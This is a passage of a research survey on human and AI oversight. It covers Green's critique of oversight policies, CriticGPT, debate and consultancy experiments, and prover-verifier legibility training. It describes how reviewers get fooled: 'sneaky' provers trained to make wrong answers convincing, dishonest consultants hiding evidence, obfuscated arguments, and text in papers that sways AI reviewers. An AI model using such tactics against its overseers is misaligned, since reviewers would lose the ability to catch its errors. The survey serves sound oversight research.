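Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that such policies can make matters worse. He surveyed 41 policies from around the world and found that they rarely cite evidence that people can do the oversight required. The evidence he reviews mostly suggests that people can't. London police judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct at three times the true rate. American judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, in ways that increased detention and racial disparities. Automation bias persisted even after training and explicit instructions to verify.

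Green argues that requiring oversight that doesn't work has two harmful effects. Officials feel safe adopting a flawed system because a person will check it. When the system then causes harm, that person takes the blame, despite having had little power over its design. A developer who approves an agent's command late in a long session is in a similar position.

Green also criticises guidance that treats frequent disagreement with an algorithm as proof of meaningful oversight. The same criticism applies to the 97% approval rate in Claude Code. A company could lower that figure by telling reviewers to reject more requests, but they might just reject more good ones.

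Sterz and colleagues agree that the evidence is mixed but read it more hopefully. They cite cases in which operators caught automated systems' errors, and research on the conditions that help. In their view, an overseer is effective only with the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own attention and actions, and the intention to reduce the risk. For example, a reviewer may be able to reject a command but not understand it, and a moderator with enough power and knowledge may be too tired to pay attention.

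Much of Green's evidence concerns predictions that nobody can check at the time, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, but a code reviewer can often run a test. His conclusion therefore applies less to some reviewers, though it still largely applies to a rater who has ten minutes to judge unfamiliar material.

Green wants agencies to justify in writing why an algorithm is suitable, show evidence that the planned human oversight works, and get public approval before using the algorithm. He doesn't propose removing people. The conditions Sterz and colleagues list are compatible with this, since an agency could use them to design the overseer's job and then test whether people can do it. For an AI company, the corresponding evidence would be how often reviewers wrongly approve realistic planted items under normal deadlines, with misleading explanations included, though Article 14 doesn't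 require anyone to measure this.

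## Critiques, debate and checkable answers as help for reviewers

Planted errors can show which mistakes reviewers miss, but giving reviewers more time won't help much if the work is too hard for them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) asked OpenAI's contractors to review short pieces of code in which other contractors had planted bugs. The reviewers had a median of five years' Python experience, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Language models still caught substantially more bugs. The reviewers wrote shorter reviews than the models and sometimes lacked the specialist knowledge they needed.

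A model can help a reviewer find errors, but its help is also model-written text and can be wrong or misleading. A reviewer who accepts its verdict without checking is still deferring to a model, only a different one.

### Models that look for flaws

OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) found that people noticed flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critique. McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI later built CriticGPT from GPT-4 to write critiques that help people find flaws in code.

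Training a critic is hard because raters may be unable to judge an obscure criticism. The researchers therefore had contractors add a subtle bug to code that ChatGPT had written and describe it. They asked for bugs that an existing critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code, already knowing one bug that a good critique should find. The researchers trained CriticGPT on these rankings with otherwise ordinary RLHF.

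Contractors preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on naturally occurring ChatGPT errors. The researchers also ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless. When the critic reported a problem, another person read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases judged that the problem substantially lowered the rating. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of the "flawless" answers. The comparison is biased in the critic's favor because the 24% covers only answers it had flagged, and some raters may have believed a false criticism.

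CriticGPT invented bugs and raised trivial complaints more often than people did. Longer critiques caught more real bugs but also contained more invented ones. To control this, the researchers generated many critiques of each answer and chose the one with the highest value of

reward model's score + c × number of passages criticised

A larger c favours longer critiques. The researchers say they don't know which balance would be best for training.

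Suppose 100 of 1,000 answers contain a serious error, and a critic finds 80 of them but also wrongly reports one in 180 of the 900 good answers. Only 80 of its 260 warnings (31%) are correct. A rater who believes them all will reject a fifth of the good answers. A rater who learns that most warnings are false may start to ignore them, as the clinicians did with their reminders.

Contractors who edited a draft from CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, with fewer invented bugs than CriticGPT. CriticGPT attaches each comment to a quoted passage, which probably helped. In one example, a program was supposed to open files only from a permitted folder. CriticGPT flagged that a folder with a similar name would also pass the check, which a reviewer can test in a minute.

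McAleese and colleagues did not train a new model on ratings made with the critic's help, so they couldn't show that catching more bugs leads to a better model. They warn that a critic might remove some human biases but introduce consistent new ones, which more ratings would not remove. Their tests also left out large projects and bugs spread across many lines, which reviewers of coding agents often face.

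A critic can mislead reviewers by directing their attention to minor faults, even if the faults are real. *AI Reviews Are Biased Towards the Appendix* (2026) reports that the latest models draw most of their criticism of scientific papers from the appendix, whereas human reviewers weigh the appendix differently from the main text. The study did not check whether the criticisms were correct, but a reviewer who works through them may have little time left for the paper's main claim.

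In 2025, Rishub Jain, Sophie Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how to combine human and AI ratings in fact-checking. They found that using the AI's rating when the AI was confident and a person's rating when it wasn't worked better than relying on either alone. Human raters who had help from the AI relied on it too much when they were shown its verdict and explanation. Showing them search results and evidence worked better.

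A critique also helps little if the person or model reading it doesn't check it. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a strong model solved programming or logic problems and a weaker model judged the solutions. In three of five pairs of models, adding a critic cut the judge's false approval rate by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points, with little change in false rejections. A single critique worked about as well as a longer exchange with rebuttals.

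In the other two pairs, the critic made no difference. It was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked less when it had a critique to read. One judge did its own checking in 67% to 82% of its correct verdicts without a critic, but in 16% to 31% with one. Five pairs are too few to separate these two causes. The experiment had no human judges, but a tired reviewer could easily treat a critique as a reason not to look at the code.

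*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) and *Beyond Imitation* (Teo, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) both report that text in a paper can also sway AI reviewers without any improvement in the evidence.

### Debate and consultancy

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* in 2018. Two equally capable models argue for different answers, and a less knowledgeable judge picks the winner. Each model can improve its chance of winning by exposing the other's false claims. If the true side usually wins, training models to win debates should teach them to argue truthfully.

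Researchers often compare debate with *consultancy*, in which the judge questions a single model that argues for an assigned answer, which is wrong half the time. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position, although an ordinary model chooses its own answer and may be right far more than half the time.

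In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) tested both methods with human debaters, most of them from a university debating team. The debaters argued about science-fiction stories of roughly 5,000 words that the judges had not read. Judges gave a probability for each of two answers and could ask for more rounds. Their score was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of extra rounds. A judge who said 50% and stopped at once scored −1, while one who reached 90% after two extra rounds scored about −0.25. The formula rewards honest probabilities and makes judges pay for extra time.

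Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after a consultancy. Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters and consultants, debate lost its advantage, with judges 78% accurate compared with 80% for consultancy. GPT-4 seems to have been bad at arguing for wrong answers, since judges were right 87% of the time when it did so and only 74% when it argued for the right answer. Current models are much more persuasive, so the results with skilled humans may be a better guide to them. But those results come from only 19 participants, and the researchers added consultancy partway through instead of assigning the methods at random from the start.

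Debaters and consultants could also reveal short verified quotes, which the software highlighted so judges knew the words came from the story. This stopped them from inventing quotations but not from choosing misleading ones. Consultants quoted more of the story per round than the two debaters together, yet judges did worse in consultancies. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts after consultancies, the judge had failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote the missing passage. A code-review tool could similarly show test results taken directly from the log, while a second model looks for failures that the agent's summary left out.

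In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), language models debated questions from the same collection, also with verified quotes. Human judges reached 88% accuracy, compared with 60% for people who had neither the story nor a debate. Judges also became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

Earlier debates were less successful. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues tried one or two rounds of human-written arguments on this kind of question. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) says these debates often failed to beat simple baselines. The short format may have contributed. In Michael and colleagues' study, a quarter of the wrong verdicts after debates came from judges who stopped after one round, before either side could answer the other.

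The judges in Parrish's study could also see the passage, though only for a limited time. According to Elasky and colleagues, debate has less of an advantage when judges can see the passage, so part of the advantage probably comes from debaters finding evidence for them. A reviewer who can already see all the code should therefore expect less benefit than the 84% and 88% figures suggest.

Two newer experiments tested judges who already had opinions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views about the disease and half were sceptical. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used unfamiliar scientific topics, and about half of their judges started with a false belief about the topic. The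 debaters were GPT-4o in the first study and Claude Opus 4.5 in the second.

| | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 claims, debate | 63.2% | 70.1% |
| COVID-19 claims, consultancy | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Scientific topics, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Scientific topics, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the right answer and then faced a consultant arguing for the wrong one were right only 49% of the time afterwards. Debate did clearly better than consultancy for people with mainstream views, but the difference for sceptics was too small to rule out chance. Sessions took about 11 minutes, so a debate would take most of the time a rater has for a task, and a moderator would have no time for one.

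The 16-point gain in the newer study is less impressive than it looks, because judges started below 50% and random guessing after the debate would also have raised their accuracy. The percentages imply that there were 92 judges, which gives a 95% interval of roughly 48% to 68% for their final accuracy. The debate changed judges' answers, but because the interval includes 50%, this experiment alone can't show that they did better than chance afterwards.

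Judges' confidence after a debate partly predicted whether they were right. Across the debate and group experiments, those who rated their confidence at 75 or more out of 100 were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judges. A company could accept confident verdicts and send the rest to an expert. Combining several judges' votes also helped, raising accuracy to 62.5%, or to 65.3% when more confident judges' votes counted for more. Discussion among the judges after the debate did not improve accuracy.

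Debate was less reliable with AI judges. In Carro and colleagues' tests without planted beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance. A developer who wants to replace human judges with models can't assume that the results for humans will apply to models.

### Answers written to be checked

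Developers can also train a model to write answers that a less capable reader can check, a quality known as *legibility*. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) first trained a model without this goal, rewarding it only for correct final answers to grade-school maths problems. The model became more accurate, but its solutions grew longer, often solved the same problem several times, and eventually became largely unintelligible.

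In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), people who had 45 seconds to check a solution made nearly twice as many errors on highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The model's reward didn't depend on whether anyone could follow its work, although nobody had rewarded it for confusing readers. The tangled programs in the disputed RLHF experiment may have a similar explanation.

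The researchers' remedy was a game between a large model, the *prover*, and a much smaller one, the *verifier*. Each round has three steps:

1. The verifier learns to score correct solutions above incorrect ones, using examples from earlier rounds.
2. The prover writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role it earns the most for correct solutions that convince the verifier, and in the "sneaky" role for incorrect solutions that do so.
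3. The researchers add the prover's new solutions to the verifier's next training set, so that old tricks stop working.

Ideally, the verifier accepts every correct solution from the helpful prover (*completeness*) and rejects every incorrect one, even from a prover trying to fool it (*soundness*). In the approval formula, t would be 100% and f would stay at zero under attack. Kirchner and colleagues aimed only to approximate this, since neither neural networks nor people are perfect checkers.

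The verifier was a small model, but people also became faster and more accurate at checking the helpful solutions over successive rounds of training. They became less accurate on the sneaky solutions, whose mistakes grew subtler, though the researchers say the study of those solutions had design flaws. By the end, the helpful solutions were as easy to check as the original model's and considerably more accurate.

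The legible model's solutions were still less accurate than those of the model trained only for correctness. The researchers call this loss the *legibility tax*. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (Kim and Lee, 2026) puts it at 20 percentage points, from 80% accuracy to 60%.

Whether the legibility tax is acceptable depends on how much harm errors do. Suppose reviewers approve 90% of correct solutions from either model, but 10% of the legible model's wrong solutions and 40% of the other model's.

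| Out of 100 solutions | Correct and approved | Wrong and approved |
|---|---|---|
| Legible model, 60% accurate | 54 | 4 |
| Other model, 80% accurate | 72 | 8 |

Legibility halves the number of wrong approvals but results in 18 fewer correct solutions. This trade-off may be worthwhile for commands that could delete a database but not for homework help.

Kim and Lee try to avoid the tax by training two models, a solver that learns only to solve problems and a translator that rewrites its solutions in a checkable form without changing the answers. The translator loses reward if it makes one of the solver's wrong answers convincing. In a small test, the solver was 57.0% accurate and the translated solutions 56.9%, while a model trained with a version of the original method reached only 22.3%. Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

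A translation also doesn't necessarily show how the solver reached its answer. This hardly matters for a maths problem, where a valid proof is enough. It matters more when a reviewer wants to know why an agent deleted a file, because a clear explanation written afterwards may leave out the real reason.

Showing more of the work doesn't necessarily make an answer easier to judge. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that elaborate records of the steps taken led some AI overseers to confidently reject correct work, though the records did not make overseers miss errors.

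### Whether truth has the advantage

Debate and prover-verifier training both depend on truth being easier to defend than falsehood. For debate, Michael and colleagues state the condition as "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

Their results give it some support. Accuracy was higher in debates between skilled humans than between GPT-4 models, but in consultancy it was lower with skilled humans than with GPT-4. In 46% of the mistaken verdicts after human debates, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence, so a better debater might have won. But dishonest debaters would improve too, and the researchers acknowledge that liars may have winning strategies that their participants didn't discover.

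Kirchner and colleagues tested a less favourable case, rewarding the prover only for convincing the verifier. They continued the training in each round until the prover's accuracy fell below 20%. Verifiers retrained on the resulting mistakes generally took longer to fool, and some could not be fooled within the time allowed. The advantage of correct answers therefore depended on how well the verifier had learned to recognise earlier tricks.

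Long arguments can remove that advantage. Suppose an argument has 100 steps, one of them wrong, and a reviewer has time to check three. If an honest debater can point to the wrong step, one check is enough. If the debater can tell only that the conclusion looks false, the reviewer has to choose steps at random and has a 3% chance of finding the mistake. Researchers call such cases *obfuscated arguments*. In 2025, Jonah Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed a new form of debate to reduce the problem. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* proposes that the models work together to reduce a dispute to a few simple points that the judge can verify. Even then, a reviewer may check the right step and miss the error.

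These methods also help less when there is no ground truth. Prover-verifier training needs problems with known answers. In a debate over the farming cooperative's choice between two measures of productivity, neither side would be lying. The debate could still help an analyst by presenting the option that the agent didn't favour. But if developers trained models to win such debates, they would be rewarding persuasion, because there is no correct answer.

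Debate can also fail when the debaters share a misconception, because the one assigned to the true answer may defend it badly and neither may raise the decisive objection. Carro and colleagues found a related pattern in panels of seven AI judges, some of which they had told to believe something false. When all seven were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer more often (16.5%) than a wrong one (8.6%). In panels that mixed models and personas, they gave up a correct answer less often (11.1%) than a wrong one (27.8%).

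Kirchner and colleagues' training failed when the verifier was as large as the prover, perhaps because a prover can more easily predict the mistakes of a model like itself. It also failed when the verifier was far too small. So a company can't rely on a critic merely because it is the strongest model available, especially if the same model wrote the work. The company could first test the critic on planted errors that its human reviewers miss, since a critic that misses the same errors adds little.
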